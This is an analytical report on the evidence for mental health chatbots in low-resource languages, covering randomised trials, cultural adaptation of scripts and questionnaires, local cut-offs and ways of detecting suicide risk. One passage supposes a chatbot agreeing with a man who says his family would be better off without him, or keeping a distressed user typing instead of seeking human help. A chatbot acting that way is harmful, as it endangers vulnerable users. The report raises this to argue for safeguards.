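The main trial randomly assigned 344 distressed people aged 18 to 21 to STARS or to a website with basic information about emotions and a list of services. *A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* (Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) reports effect sizes, or differences between the groups in standard deviations, of 0.70 for anxiety and 0.61 for depression three months after treatment. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.61 means that the average STARS user had less severe depression than about 73% of the comparison group. People with more severe symptoms benefited about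 as much as the others.

This is strong evidence for Salam and the calls combined, but the trial could not separate their effects. The comparison group had neither, so the benefit may have come mainly from the five friendly calls, mainly from the lessons, or from both. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, which tends to inflate differences between groups. *Effectiveness of a self-help chatbot for conflict-affected youth*, a page by Elrha, the charity that funded the research, says that nobody reported an adverse event. With about 172 people in the STARS group, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, and the researchers had already excluded people at imminent risk of suicide.

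The calls seem to have worked much better in the main trial than in the pilot. Of the 30 people who received STARS in the pilot, 11 completed at least eight lessons and only 4 took all five calls. In the main trial, users completed more than seven of the ten lessons on average and took four of the five calls. *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health* (Dardas, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that changes to the e-helpers' training and supervision may explain the improvement. If so, an organisation that copies the script but cuts back on the training could get results like the pilot's.

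Dardas and colleagues interviewed 21 people involved in STARS: eight users, four e-helpers, their supervisor, and eight people from charities, government and universities. The researchers describe four tensions.

One trade-off is between a standard programme and individual needs. Some users had finished talking after seven or eight minutes, while others wanted more than 20, and an e-helper found it hard to cut them off. Users also disliked the limited choice of replies and noticed grammatical mistakes. One said, "Sometimes I feel like I am talking with a machine." Pre-written text has these drawbacks, but clinicians can check it in advance, and the grammar at least is easy to fix.

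Privacy caused another disagreement. Young people who would never have gone to a psychiatrist liked that nobody could see them seeking help. But a professional in the group said she would never let her child use a program whose administrators were anonymous. Dardas and colleagues propose that users go by pseudonyms while the organisation keeps their identities in a separate encrypted file, which authorised staff may open only when someone is in danger. Without such a file, a service that detects a crisis may be unable to contact anyone.

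Users trusted the e-helpers because they were warm and easy to talk to, whereas officials worried that the helpers had no professional qualifications. The trial also had money, technical support and close supervision, which a ministry or charity may not be able to maintain in an ordinary service. One interviewee's organisation had already cut staff after losing American aid. WHO intends to release STARS if a second trial, in Lithuania, also succeeds, according to Elrha's *Research Snapshot* (2026). Success there would be encouraging, but it would not show whether a poorer health system can staff the calls, because Lithuania is a high-income country.

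### What happens without the calls

Step-by-Step, an older WHO programme, offers some evidence about how much the calls contribute. Users follow a five-session story about someone who feels low and gradually becomes active again. Developers adapted it for Syrians, Lebanese and Palestinians and recorded all the text as audio for people who cannot read.

In two trials in Lebanon, trained helpers contacted users of a digital mental health programme for 15 minutes every week, by phone or message. In Egypt, Germany and Sweden, Syrian refugees received the same programme without scheduled contact, but could message a helper if they wanted to. *A self-guided digital mental health intervention for Syrian refugees* (Burchert, Alkneme and colleagues, 2026) reports the German and Swedish results and summarises those from Lebanon and Egypt.

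| Country | Contact with helpers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon (two trials) | Every week | Small to medium benefits |
| Egypt | On request | Small benefits |
| Germany (559 people) | On request; 15% used it | No significant benefit; 86% dropped out |
| Sweden (184 people) | On request; 8% used it | No significant benefit; 82% dropped out |

The pattern favours scheduled contact, but none of these trials randomly assigned people to have it or not. The results may also differ because refugees in Berlin lead different lives from those in Beirut, and because the programme's developers did not adapt it again for Europe. People in Germany and Sweden who completed at least four of the five sessions had less distress than the comparison group, but they were a small and determined minority who might have recovered anyway. The German and Swedish figures show fairly clearly that offering help on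 request does little, because most people never ask for it.

Scheduled contact does not guarantee that people stay, either. *Piloting a Digital App Based on the Friendship Bench* describes an app in Palestine that connected users with coaches. Of the 70 people who enrolled, 5 completed the programme and another 5 needed referral to specialists. Recruitment began two months before the war in Gaza, which may account for much of the dropout, but a service for places in crisis has to expect such conditions.

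### Evidence on generative chatbots

Trials of generative chatbots provide little evidence about how they would perform in a low-resource language. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of studies with adolescents and young adults, found small to moderate benefits overall. The benefits were larger for chatbots that generate replies or select them from a stored collection than for other kinds. But none of the included studies focused on low-resource settings, and the studies of these chatbots may also have differed from the others in their users or comparison groups.

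Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 English-speaking adults to a generative chatbot based on a recognised therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no chatbot. Deployers elsewhere could use the same design. Many people in Kampala or Karachi already have ChatGPT on their phones, so a purpose-built service in Luganda or Urdu needs to be better than ChatGPT, and comparing it with a leaflet cannot show whether it is.

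A generative chatbot with proper human backup may need nearly as many staff as a guided one. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a service in which clinicians tried to contact users after a risk alert. Over 30 days, 650 users produced 284 alerts. Most came from a questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts that had a low alert threshold, and 50 came from the conversations. At the same rate, 10,000 users would produce almost 150 alerts a day. The clinicians usually made their first attempt within minutes, yet they reached only 73 of the 172 people who triggered an alert. A typical low-income country could not staff such a service with clinicians.

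### People the trials turned away

Nearly all of these results come from people who had already passed a check for suicide risk.

| Programme | People excluded | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship Bench, adults | Those with suicidal intent | Staff referred them to one of two hospitals in Harare |
| Friendship Bench, ages 16 to 19 | Those with suicidal intent | Staff referred them for care |
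| STARS (rule from the pilot) | Those who had acted to end their lives, or who had or might have a plan for the next two weeks | The website urged them to seek care and gave contact details |
| Step-by-Step, Germany and Sweden | Those with serious suicidal thoughts or a plan | The app gave information about other services |

The Friendship Bench kept people in the programme if they had suicidal thoughts but no suicidal intent. *Trained lay health workers reduce common mental disorder symptoms of adults* (Munetsi, Simms and colleagues, 2018) reports that 75 of the 573 participants had thought about suicide in the previous week. They benefited about as much as everyone else. Relative to usual care, the programme reduced their scores by 5.4 symptoms and other participants' scores by 4.9. After six months, 2.3% of the Friendship Bench group had suicidal thoughts, compared with 12.3% of the usual-care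 group. The number of people with suicidal thoughts was small, but these results are a good reason not to send away everyone who mentions suicide. The results also depended on someone judging whether a person who thought about dying meant to act on it, and on a supervisor who could arrange an immediate referral.

STARS gave its excluded applicants much less help. The website asked for a phone number or email address only after someone had passed the screening, so the team could not find out whether a person at imminent risk had called the helpline. That may be acceptable in a study, where the alternative is to enrol people in a programme that cannot keep them safe. But a permanent service that worked this way would give less human help to people at imminent risk, who need it most, than to its other users.

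A chatbot open to anyone can ask the same screening questions, but some people will answer "no" to get in, and others will become suicidal weeks later. In the study with 650 users, about one in five screened positive for suicide risk at the start. A general-purpose assistant can't sensibly question everyone who opens it to translate a letter. The low rates of harm in these trials are therefore weak evidence that an open chatbot would be safe, even if it gives similar advice.

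### What the trials imply for chatbots

People who promote mental health chatbots sometimes argue that if a lay worker with eight years of schooling and a manual can treat depression, a language model trained on every therapy textbook should be able to as well.

The comparison leaves out most of what the woman in Harare contributed. She spoke Shona as her clients did and knew what *kufungisisa* meant. She could see when a client was crying or drunk. If a plan had failed, she could visit the client at home and find out why. She also followed a narrow set of steps, and her supervisors could listen to recordings and correct her. The trials tested all of this together. They show that supervised people with a limited task and a clear manual can help, but give no direct evidence about software that replaces them.

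STARS comes closer, because software delivered all the lessons. Its results suggest that software can deliver the content of a short therapy, at least when clinicians have checked the text and people keep in touch with the user. The results do not carry over to a generative chatbot that teaches the same ten lessons, because its wording will differ from user to user. Moving to another language is also a bigger change for a generative chatbot. Translators can rewrite a fixed script in Twi, and local readers can correct every line. With a generative chatbot, they can correct only the instructions and a sample of replies.

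This doesn't show that a generative chatbot couldn't replace the e-helper. An e-helper's main tasks are to encourage people and explain the exercises, and a good language model may be able to do both, at least in a language it knows well. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the fixed lessons and randomly assigning users to calls from a person, conversations with a model, or neither. Until someone runs such a trial in the language concerned, a deployer who replaces the calls is removing a part of the programme that may have produced most of the benefit.

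### Is an imperfect chatbot better than no care?

The most serious argument against strict requirements is that where mental health workers are few, most people with depression will never see one. A chatbot that helps some of them a little seems better than nothing, even if it falls well short of professional care. If so, every rule that delays the chatbot, or makes it too expensive for a small charity, leaves people without help they could have had. One STARS user, explaining why he joined, said, "I couldn't afford to see a psychiatrist."

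The history of task-shifting also supports this argument, because a health service that insisted on qualified therapists would never have allowed the Friendship Bench. Refusing to offer a chatbot also doesn't keep people away from AI. A young man in Nairobi who finds no purpose-built service in Swahili can still ask ChatGPT, which has no human helper who can phone him.

One reply is that "no care" misdescribes what people would otherwise have. Someone in distress may talk to a sister, a pastor, a nurse or a lay worker, and many people recover with time, as half of the comparison group did in SMART Mental Health. A chatbot should be compared with that support and natural recovery. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a small London trial in which researchers randomly assigned 76 patients waiting for therapy to use Wysa or just wait. Depression scores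 changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, which suggests that a chatbot may not always improve on what people already have. The trial lost 30 participants and could easily have missed a modest benefit, and its patients had therapy to look forward to. Even with these limitations, the result is a reason to test the claim that a chatbot is better than nothing.

A chatbot could also leave someone worse off. It may agree with a man who says his family would be happier without him, or keep a woman typing when she would otherwise have gone to a neighbour for help. The shortage of workers increases both the benefit of a good chatbot and the harm from a bad one, and the shortage alone doesn't show which effect is larger. Since models behave differently across languages, a chatbot that helps overall in English could do more harm than good in Khasi.

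Even when a chatbot's benefits outweigh its harms, a particular launch may not be justified. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot, 1,000 of them feel lastingly better, and 10 come to serious harm they would otherwise have avoided. Some people would accept that exchange. But suppose a checked crisis message in the local language and a phone number that someone answers would have protected 8 of the 10 and kept nearly all the benefit. The deployer was then choosing between a safer and a more dangerous version of the chatbot. Being better than no chatbot can justify leaving out a precaution only if the precaution is so expensive that the service could not exist with it.

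Another objection is that it is unfair for poorer countries to have to accept a chatbot that Swedish regulators would not allow. If they do accept it, governments may come to treat it as a substitute for training people, and the temporary arrangement may become permanent. Defenders of task-shifting faced a similar complaint, that lay workers were second-rate care for the poor. They responded by training and supervising the workers, limiting their duties and measuring the results in randomised trials. A chatbot company that cites the Friendship Bench as a precedent should expect to meet the same conditions.

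So the argument from unmet need justifies some chatbots much better than others. It is convincing for a guided chatbot with fixed lessons, and fairly convincing for an unguided one that teaches breathing exercises, explains what depression is and tells people where to find help. Most people may stop using the unguided chatbot, but it is unlikely to hurt many of them if it doesn't invite them to confide in it. The argument is weakest for a new generative service that is presented as a counsellor in a language nobody has tested it in.

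General-purpose assistants are a special case because people already confide in them in Luganda and Twi. A developer could make its assistant decline every emotional conversation in those languages, but that would turn away lonely people as well as suicidal ones, and many would switch to English or to a less careful product. Unmet need is therefore a reason to improve how these assistants respond in the languages people use.

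## Adapting the content and questionnaires to a language and culture

Any kind of chatbot needs its lessons, crisis messages and questionnaires translated into the users' language. A grammatical translation can still mean the wrong thing, or describe sadness in a way that people in Harare or Freetown would not. Translation is therefore only one part of cultural adaptation, which means systematically changing a treatment so that it works for people other than those it was designed for.

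### Three frameworks

In 1995, the psychologist Guillermo Bernal and colleagues published the ecological validity model, which gives a team eight things to check when adapting a treatment. It was the first detailed model for this purpose, according to *Meaning-centered psychotherapy for Chinese caregivers of patients with advanced cancer*. Bah, Wurie and colleagues (2025) used it in *The cultural adaptation of the Friendship Bench Intervention* to adapt the Zimbabwean programme for pregnant women and new mothers in Sierra Leone, where most people speak Krio as a common language.

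| Dimension | What the team checks | What changed in Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Whether the wording sounds natural and carries the right feeling | Krio expressions replaced psychiatric labels |
| Persons | Whether clients can trust and identify with the helper | Volunteers from mother-to-mother support groups became the counsellors |
| Metaphors | Whether sayings and stories are familiar | Local proverbs replaced Zimbabwean ones |
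| Content | Whether examples respect local values and customs | New case stories used names such as Hawa and Sia |
| Concepts | Whether the explanation of the problem makes sense | The manual linked body, thoughts, feelings and spirit |
| Goals | Whether clients would want the result on offer | Goals included social life as well as fewer symptoms |
| Methods | Whether people can do the exercises | Pictures replaced much of the text, and a calendar showed the time of day by the position of the sun |
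| Context | Whether money, stigma or transport gets in the way | Session times fitted around local events |

A chatbot has no counsellor, so "persons" refers to the character that appears to be talking: its name, age and manner.

Bernal's list puts a new illustration on the same level as a new explanation of depression. Eva Heim and Brandon Kohrt's later framework puts the decisions in order. A team first finds out how people name and explain distress. It then decides whether to keep, change or drop each component of the treatment, such as problem-solving or role-play. Last, it decides on delivery, including pictures, dialect and whether people take part alone or in groups. *C'mon, let's talk*, a pilot with Filipino domestic workers in Britain, followed these three stages. Researchers often call changes to delivery "surface" adaptation and changes that respond to people's beliefs about illness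 "deep" adaptation. *Reporting Cultural Adaptation in Psychological Trials* (Heim, Mewes and colleagues, 2021) recommends that the explanation of a treatment offer users something new but stay close enough to what they already believe that they don't reject it.

ADAPT-ITT has eight phases, in which a team assesses what people need, decides which treatment to adapt, adapts it, produces a new draft, consults experts, integrates their advice, trains the staff and tests the result. As part of the assessment in Sierra Leone, the team asked 96 people to list the problems of pregnant women and new mothers, and held 16 longer interviews. Most women blamed their distress on poverty, conflict with partners and similar troubles, and did not see it as a medical problem. This was one reason the team chose the Friendship Bench, which helps people solve practical problems. Support-group volunteers later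 acted out sessions with ten women, and the team revised the manual after hearing their comments.

The team also made changes that had little to do with culture. It cut the counsellors' training from nine days to two, reduced the problem-solving method from seven steps to four and moved the chapter on suicide assessment to an appendix. It may have had good practical reasons, since many of the volunteers read little. But the counsellors in the Zimbabwean trial had much longer training, so its results don't show that two days is enough. A chatbot team could weaken a safety step in the same way while following a respected framework, so an assessor should separately review everything the team shortened or removed.

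### Whether adaptation improves outcomes

The evidence for cultural adaptation is weaker than the number of frameworks suggests. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 trials with 4,787 participants. Adapted therapy reduced anxiety by 0.86 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 1.66, but the result for depression could have been due to chance. In 12 of the trials, the comparison group received usual care or was on a waiting list, so those trials can show whether adapted therapy is better than little or no therapy, but not whether it is better than the same therapy unadapted. The review also excluded apps and self-help programmes.

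Few researchers have compared two versions of the same treatment. Heim, Burchert and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme*, cite a meta-analysis that put the advantage of adapted versions at 0.52 standard deviations, based on a few studies. In their own trial, 222 Albanian speakers in Switzerland and Germany received one of two versions of Step-by-Step, WHO's illustrated self-help programme. One version had only surface changes, while the other also used Albanian idioms of distress, addressed the belief that suffering comes from fate and asked how recovery would help the user's family. Five people in one group and six in the other finished three of the five sessions, and only 18 of the 222 answered the final questionnaire. That was too few to show which version worked better, but the dropout in both groups showed that careful wording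 won't keep people in a programme they have other reasons to leave.

Other reviews disagree. *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders* found that, among self-help programmes with little human contact, those with more adapted elements had larger effects. But there were few studies, and teams that adapt carefully may also do everything else carefully. *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions*, a review of digital health promotion, suggests in its full title that adaptation "might not be worth the effort".

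A deployer therefore can't promise that deep adaptation will reduce depression more than a good translation. The case for checking that users understand the text is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on these trials. Crisis messages matter most, because someone who misreads a message about suicide may not call for help, whereas misreading a breathing exercise wastes only a few minutes. A dozen readers can find many such misunderstandings in an afternoon, so a charity with little money should test the crisis messages first and rewrite the rest of the course afterwards.

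### From interviews to a finished script

STARS, the guided chatbot from Jordan, took several years to develop, and its history shows most of the adaptation process. *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention* (Keyan, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work began before anyone had decided to build a chatbot.

**Interviews.** The first phase involved 236 people aged 15 to 18 in Jamaica, Nepal, Pakistan, South Africa, and the West Bank and Gaza. Interviewers spoke seven languages, including isiXhosa and Urdu, and asked about daily life, distress, phones and ways of coping. The team then tested several formats with 121 of them, who clearly preferred a chatbot and disliked long written texts. A team that already has a chatbot can ask narrower questions, such as what a neighbour would say if she were tired of living, and what her family would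 think was wrong.

Two translators, one who knows mental health terms and one who talks like the users, should work separately and then compare their versions. If they disagree, the English may be ambiguous or the language may have no neutral word for the idea, so the team should show that sentence to more readers. Teams often ask a third person to translate the result back into English. This catches changes of meaning but not stiff language, because a word-for-word translation usually matches the original when translated back. A second person might also have caught the grammatical mistakes that Jordanian users noticed in STARS.

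**Review by clinicians and people with lived experience.** Clinicians check that each exercise still serves its purpose and that the safety messages are correct. People who have been through depression or a suicidal crisis can say whether they would have kept reading. For the Jordanian version, a clinical psychologist revised the scripts, and then eight young people, eight community members and three experts in psychological treatment reviewed them.

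In a cognitive interview, someone reads a passage, explains it in their own words and says what they would do next. Asking "Is this clear?" is much less useful because polite people say yes even when it isn't. The STARS team talked to 17 people about passages it expected to cause trouble in Jordan, such as a suggestion to go swimming. By then, COVID-19 had forced WHO to move its planned trial from schools to young adults, so stories about school no longer fitted. The new stories were about exams, unemployment and money, and the chatbot used fewer emojis and a more mature tone.

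Before the work in Jordan, 26 South African teenagers field-tested an early version of the chatbot, and the team changed it after each of three rounds. The teenagers liked the character, Chommie, who sounded like a trusted older friend, but found the ready-made replies restrictive. Field tests also show practical problems that interviews miss, such as a video that uses up someone's mobile data.

Teams do not have to make every change that users ask for, but an outsider can judge their decisions only if they recorded who asked for what, who decided, and why. For example, STARS kept its reply buttons, and its lessons last at least 15 minutes although the teenagers had preferred 5 to 10. There are reasonable arguments for both decisions.

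### What happens to "kufungisisa"

The Shona idiom *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", has already been used in both a questionnaire and a treatment. Researchers in Zimbabwe interviewed 110 patients in the 1990s and collected 47 local idioms of distress, according to *Prevalence and Correlates of Common Mental Disorders among Mothers of Young Children*. The resulting Shona Symptom Questionnaire has 14 yes-or-no questions, seven from a WHO questionnaire and seven from the interviews, including one about thinking too much. The Friendship Bench then built its treatment around the idiom. Counsellors explain a client's symptoms in terms of *kufungisisa*, and the first stage of counselling is *kuvhura pfungwa*, "opening the mind".

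If a chatbot translates a Shona message into English before answering it, *kufungisisa* may become "I am thinking too much". In English, this can sound like indecision, such as difficulty choosing between two jobs, and the chatbot may advise the user to relax and stop overanalysing. The translation loses the sadness and sleeplessness that a Shona speaker would probably infer, as well as the suggestion that a real problem, such as unpaid rent or a sick child, lies behind the thoughts. Translating *kufungisisa* as "depression" isn't much better, because the word also covers anxiety and a psychiatric label may frighten the user.

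A better script would keep her word and ask about it. In English, it might read: "You said you have *kufungisisa*. Which worry keeps coming back? Is it stopping you from sleeping?" It would then ask directly about thoughts of suicide. A Shona speaker should write the text directly in Shona, using the English only as a list of what to cover. The team would use cognitive interviews to find out whether readers take the questions as an offer of help or as a hint that they are going mad.

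Even this script would suit only Shona speakers. *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* reports that people use a similar phrase both about everyday struggles and to explain "madness". A South Sudanese refugee quoted in *My home is (now) at peace* linked overthinking to being suicidal. *Okweraliikirira and Okwenyamira* reports that people in Rakai, in southern Uganda, use the Luganda words *okweraliikirira* for worry and *okwenyamira* for being deep in thought, and generally consider the second more serious. Translating both as "worrying" hides a difference that might matter a great deal for the student in Kampala. In Sierra Leone, Bah and colleagues removed *kufungisisa* and used Krio idioms such as *poil at*, roughly "spoiled heart", which a program that translates literally might treat as a heart complaint.

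A team needs somewhere to keep this knowledge. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (Kandala, Kandala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a database that links everyday expressions to each other and to clinical terms. Native speakers, clinicians and cultural experts would review each link, and the database would record where the expression came from. If the reviewers could not agree, it would keep both meanings. The paper gives no evidence that this design improves care. Most charities could not afford anything so elaborate, but a spreadsheet with the same columns would do, and it could start from existing collections such as the NIMHANS mood phrases.

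### Why a translated questionnaire needs its own cut-off

Many services use a questionnaire to decide who needs more help. The PHQ-9 asks how often someone has had nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27, and in the United States a score of 10 or more usually counts as probable depression. A score of 10 can mean something different in another language or setting. If the translated word for "feeling down" is stronger than the English, fewer people will report it. People may report a heavy head or a painful heart, which the questionnaire doesn't ask about. HIV or hunger can cause tiredness and poor appetite, which add points whether or not someone is depressed.

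Finding the right cut-off takes local validation, usually against a diagnostic interview. Sensitivity and specificity here are measured across people with and without the disorder, not across conversations. The figures in this table come from *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Task-Shifted Intervention to Enhance Adherence*, *Validity and item response theory properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* and *Prevalence and Associations of Psychological Distress*.

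| Questionnaire and place | Positive score | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, United States | 10 or more | 88% | 88% |
| PHQ-9, Zimbabwe | 11 or more | 85% | 69% |
| PHQ-9, Tanzania | 9 or more | 78% | 87% |
| PHQ-9, Malawi | 9 or more | 64% | 94% |
| PHQ-9, South Africa | 9 or more | 49% | 94% |
| Shona questionnaire, original validation | 8 or more | 67% | 83% |
| Shona questionnaire, original validation | 7 or more | 74% | 79% |
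| Shona questionnaire, later validation with HIV patients | 9 or more | 84% | 73% |

The two rows from the original Shona validation show that a lower cut-off finds more cases but also wrongly flags more people. Suppose 1,000 people answer and 200 of them have a disorder. With a cut-off of 8, the questionnaire finds 134 of the 200 and wrongly flags 136 others. With a cut-off of 7, it finds 148 and wrongly flags 168, so staff have to see 14 more people who need help and 32 more who don't. A survey in eastern Zimbabwe used 7 because the researchers wanted to miss fewer cases. A clinic with one counsellor might choose 8 to limit the number of people the counsellor has to see.

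The last row is more surprising because a higher cut-off caught a larger share of cases among HIV patients than either of the lower ones had in the original study. The questionnaire and country were the same, but the patients and diagnostic standard differed. Such differences also explain much of the spread for the PHQ-9, which found between 27% and 91% of cases at the usual cut-off of 10 in earlier validations. Researchers still borrow cut-offs, however. *Church-based problem-solving therapy for adolescent girls and young women*, the 2026 protocol for a trial in Zambia, uses Zimbabwe's cut-offs for both questionnaires, although most Zambians don't speak Shona. This does little harm if a trial mainly compares average scores, but a chatbot that uses a borrowed cut-off to decide who gets a phone call could miss many people.

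### Screening in Nigerian Pidgin

Instead of asking fixed questions, a chatbot might use a language model to score what people say in their own words. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026) is based on 432 recorded spoken answers from Nigerians aged 18 to 40. Psychologists, linguists and native speakers scored each answer from 0 to 3 and explained idioms such as "my head just dey heavy", which they interpreted as low energy or mental fatigue. The researchers then trained three models on most of the answers and tested them on the remaining 42. GPT-4.1 gave the right score 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemma 3 4B and 71.8% for the smaller Phi-3-mini.

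These results show that a model can learn to score Pidgin much as this team did, but not that it can detect depression, because nobody gave the speakers a diagnostic interview. Some of the prompts also fit the PHQ-9 poorly. "Tell me about a time you had restful sleep" doesn't reveal how many nights someone has slept badly in the past two weeks, which the score should measure. With 42 answers, an accuracy of about 95% could reflect a true rate from 84% to 99%. GPT-4.1 escalated 100% of the answers about self-harm correctly, but Olufadewa and colleagues don't report how many there were. If they spread the test answers evenly over the nine topics, there were fewer than five.

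The recordings and the list of idioms may be the pilot's most valuable products. A larger study could conduct clinical interviews with the same speakers to learn how to interpret the model's scores.

### Personas and cultural prompts

Recordings like these are expensive, so developers sometimes have a model simulate a patient from the country concerned. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) took 12 fictional American patients with different levels of depression and changed only their nationality and language to produce conversations in Mandarin, Bengali and Hindi. Other models then read the conversations in pairs and judged which patient was more depressed. Guessing would be right half the time. Llama 3.1 8B was right in 84% of the English pairs it decided and 45% of the Bengali ones. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell only from 95% to 92%, a difference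 of two pairs out of 66.

Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing these labels isn't enough to create patients for other languages. They are probably right, mainly because no clinician or native speaker checked the conversations. An invented patient in Dhaka might describe his depression in textbook phrases that no real patient would use, and a model could still rank him correctly. A chatbot that passed a test with such patients might fail with real ones. The scores are weaker evidence for the conclusion. Two of the judges got more than 90% of the Bengali pairs right, so the conversations must have contained most of the information about severity, and the small models seem to have been bad at reading Bengali.

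*An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African project to rewrite a model's training material around Ubuntu, the African philosophy that a person's wellbeing depends on relationships with others. The model addresses people as "Mama" or "Tata" where appropriate, can draw on the Bible or respect for ancestors, and presents recovery as something that involves the community. Clinical psychologists reviewed its answers to case studies, and software scored the quality of the conversation. No users tried it, so the evaluation can't show how often these adaptations would put people off. For example, a woman whose family is the cause of her distress might not want to hear about community, and an atheist might stop using the app if it quotes the Bible.

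For the Bangla project described in *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) collected 625 real cases from Facebook, a television advice programme and university students. Two clinical psychologists wrote advice for 188 of them, and three models answered the rest. Another model, Grok 4, scored the advice from 1 to 5. For cultural fit, the psychologists averaged 4.6 and the models 3.6 to 3.9, which was the models' lowest result on any of the four criteria. Giving the models examples written by the psychologists and instructions to reflect before answering helped considerably, as GPT-4o mini had scored only 2.8 without them. This is encouraging for small teams, because a few dozen good examples cost far less than training a model.

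However, the psychologists and the models answered different cases, so the gap between them is only approximate. Grok 4's scores were least reliable for cases about self-destruction, where mistakes are most dangerous. Its agreement with psychologists was 0.57 for those cases and 0.71 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Annotators had rewritten dialect and Bangla in Latin letters as standard Bangla before the text was given to the models, which removed much of what makes real messages difficult. Each case had a single reply, and the people who had asked for help didn't judge the advice.

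### The requirement and the records to ask for

A deployer should adapt its safety messages, lessons and questionnaires with speakers of the language who live where the chatbot will be used, and show that these speakers understand the adapted versions as intended. Tests with model-generated patients can help developers find obvious faults but shouldn't count as evidence that people understand the content. For a generative chatbot, the requirement covers the instructions, examples and training data, and a sample of replies from the exact model that users will get. Developers of general-purpose assistants, who can't script replies for every language, can still collect idioms and have native speakers and clinicians check replies in each language they advertise.

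Heim and colleagues' reporting criteria, known as RECAPT, list eleven things that researchers should document, from the target group to changes made while a trial is running. They suggest treating a report that covers at least nine as high in quality. This measures the paperwork, and a well-documented adaptation can still be a bad one. An assessor should therefore read the records as well as count them, and ask for:

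- a description of the intended users, including dialect, age, region and whether they mix languages or share phones;
- the names or roles of the translators, reviewers and decision-makers, and the languages each of them speaks;
- the list of idioms, with the source, possible meanings and seriousness of each;
- both original translations of every safety message, with notes on how the translators settled their differences;
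- what readers in the cognitive interviews thought each safety message meant, in their own words;
- a dated log of changes, including rejected suggestions, anything the team shortened or removed, and corrections after launch;
- for each questionnaire, the local validation study, the people who took part, the diagnostic standard, and the sensitivity and specificity at the chosen cut-off and at least one other.

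If a questionnaire has not been validated locally, the service can still use it to start a conversation or follow one person's progress, but it should never withhold help because of a low score.

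## Detecting a crisis

A carefully worded crisis message helps only if the service sends it at the right moment. The student in Kampala wrote that her family would soon be able to put down their load, and the software had to detect that she might mean suicide. Developers have five main ways to identify such messages, and a service can combine several.

### Five ways to notice risk

The simplest detector is a list of words and phrases, such as "suicide" or "want to die". If a message contains one, the service takes a fixed step. A list costs almost nothing to run, and a clinician can read all of it. According to UNICEF, Buddy, a chatbot for young Ugandans, uses trigger words such as "rape" and "violence" to connect a user to a counsellor on the Sauti 116 helpline.

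CARES-MDD, a Cantonese chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong, shows how keyword lists can mistake everyday phrases for a crisis. A language model writes the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot separately checks users' messages against a list of terms such as "suicidal", "death" and "giving up". When a user types one, it stops replying and shows crisis hotlines. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* (Lo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with ten people with depression and eight clinicians. The chatbot sometimes reacted to 死啦, which contains the word for dying but which people in Hong Kong use to mean "oh no". Testers found the interruption abrupt, and several said they would have preferred the conversation to continue. The study did not measure how many real crises the list would catch, and could hardly have done so with this group, because people at acute risk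 of suicide could not take part.

Keyword lists are harder to write for languages whose verbs change form. In Swahili, *kujiua* means "to kill oneself" and *nitajiua* means "I will kill myself", so a developer might search for *jiua*. That search misses *nataka nijiue*, "I want to kill myself", because the last vowel changes. Shortening the search term to *jiu* catches this phrase, but also *kujiunga*, "to join", and *kujiuliza*, "to wonder". Informal spelling and code-mixing multiply the forms the developer must anticipate.

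A classifier learns from labelled messages and can recognise an idiom that nobody thought to put on a list, as long as the idiom appears in those messages. Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, so the service has to choose the score at which it will act.

The chat model can also assess the risk itself, following written instructions. This method needs no labelled examples, and it can take the whole conversation into account, which matters when no single message is alarming. But the model's assessments may change whenever the developer updates it, and they are less reliable in languages the model handles poorly.

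A service can instead ask people directly whether they have thought about ending their lives. This can clarify an ambiguous message and identify someone who has given no sign of risk. Some people who have had such thoughts will still say no because they are ashamed or afraid of what will happen next. A systematic review cited in the Lebanese study described below found that no suicide risk questionnaire was accurate enough to use on its own.

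The fifth method is a help button that the user can press at any time. The software doesn't need to interpret what the user says, but the user has to recognise that she needs help and decide to ask for it. Few people did so when Step-by-Step offered contact on request in Germany and Sweden. Menus can also confuse people. *Assessing the Usage and Usability of a Mental Health Advice Telephone Service* (Kabukye, 2024) reports 5,120 calls to an automated line at Butabika, Uganda's national psychiatric hospital. In 44% of them, the caller chose no option, either because they were only checking that the line worked or had not understood the recorded instructions.

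| Method | Indirect speech | Code-mixing | Voice notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Misses any phrase that nobody listed | Misses unlisted spellings and word forms | One wrongly transcribed word can hide a match or create one |
| Trained classifier | Recognises idioms like those in its examples | Weak unless the examples mix languages in the same way | Repeats the transcriber's mistakes |
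| Chat model's judgement | Can use context, but may take an idiom literally | Depends on the model and the pair of languages | May accept a fluent but wrong transcript |
| Direct questions | Avoids the problem if the user answers honestly | Little affected if the answers are buttons | Little affected if the user can press a key |
| Help button | Works only if the user decides to press it | Unaffected if the label is clear | Unaffected if the user can find it |

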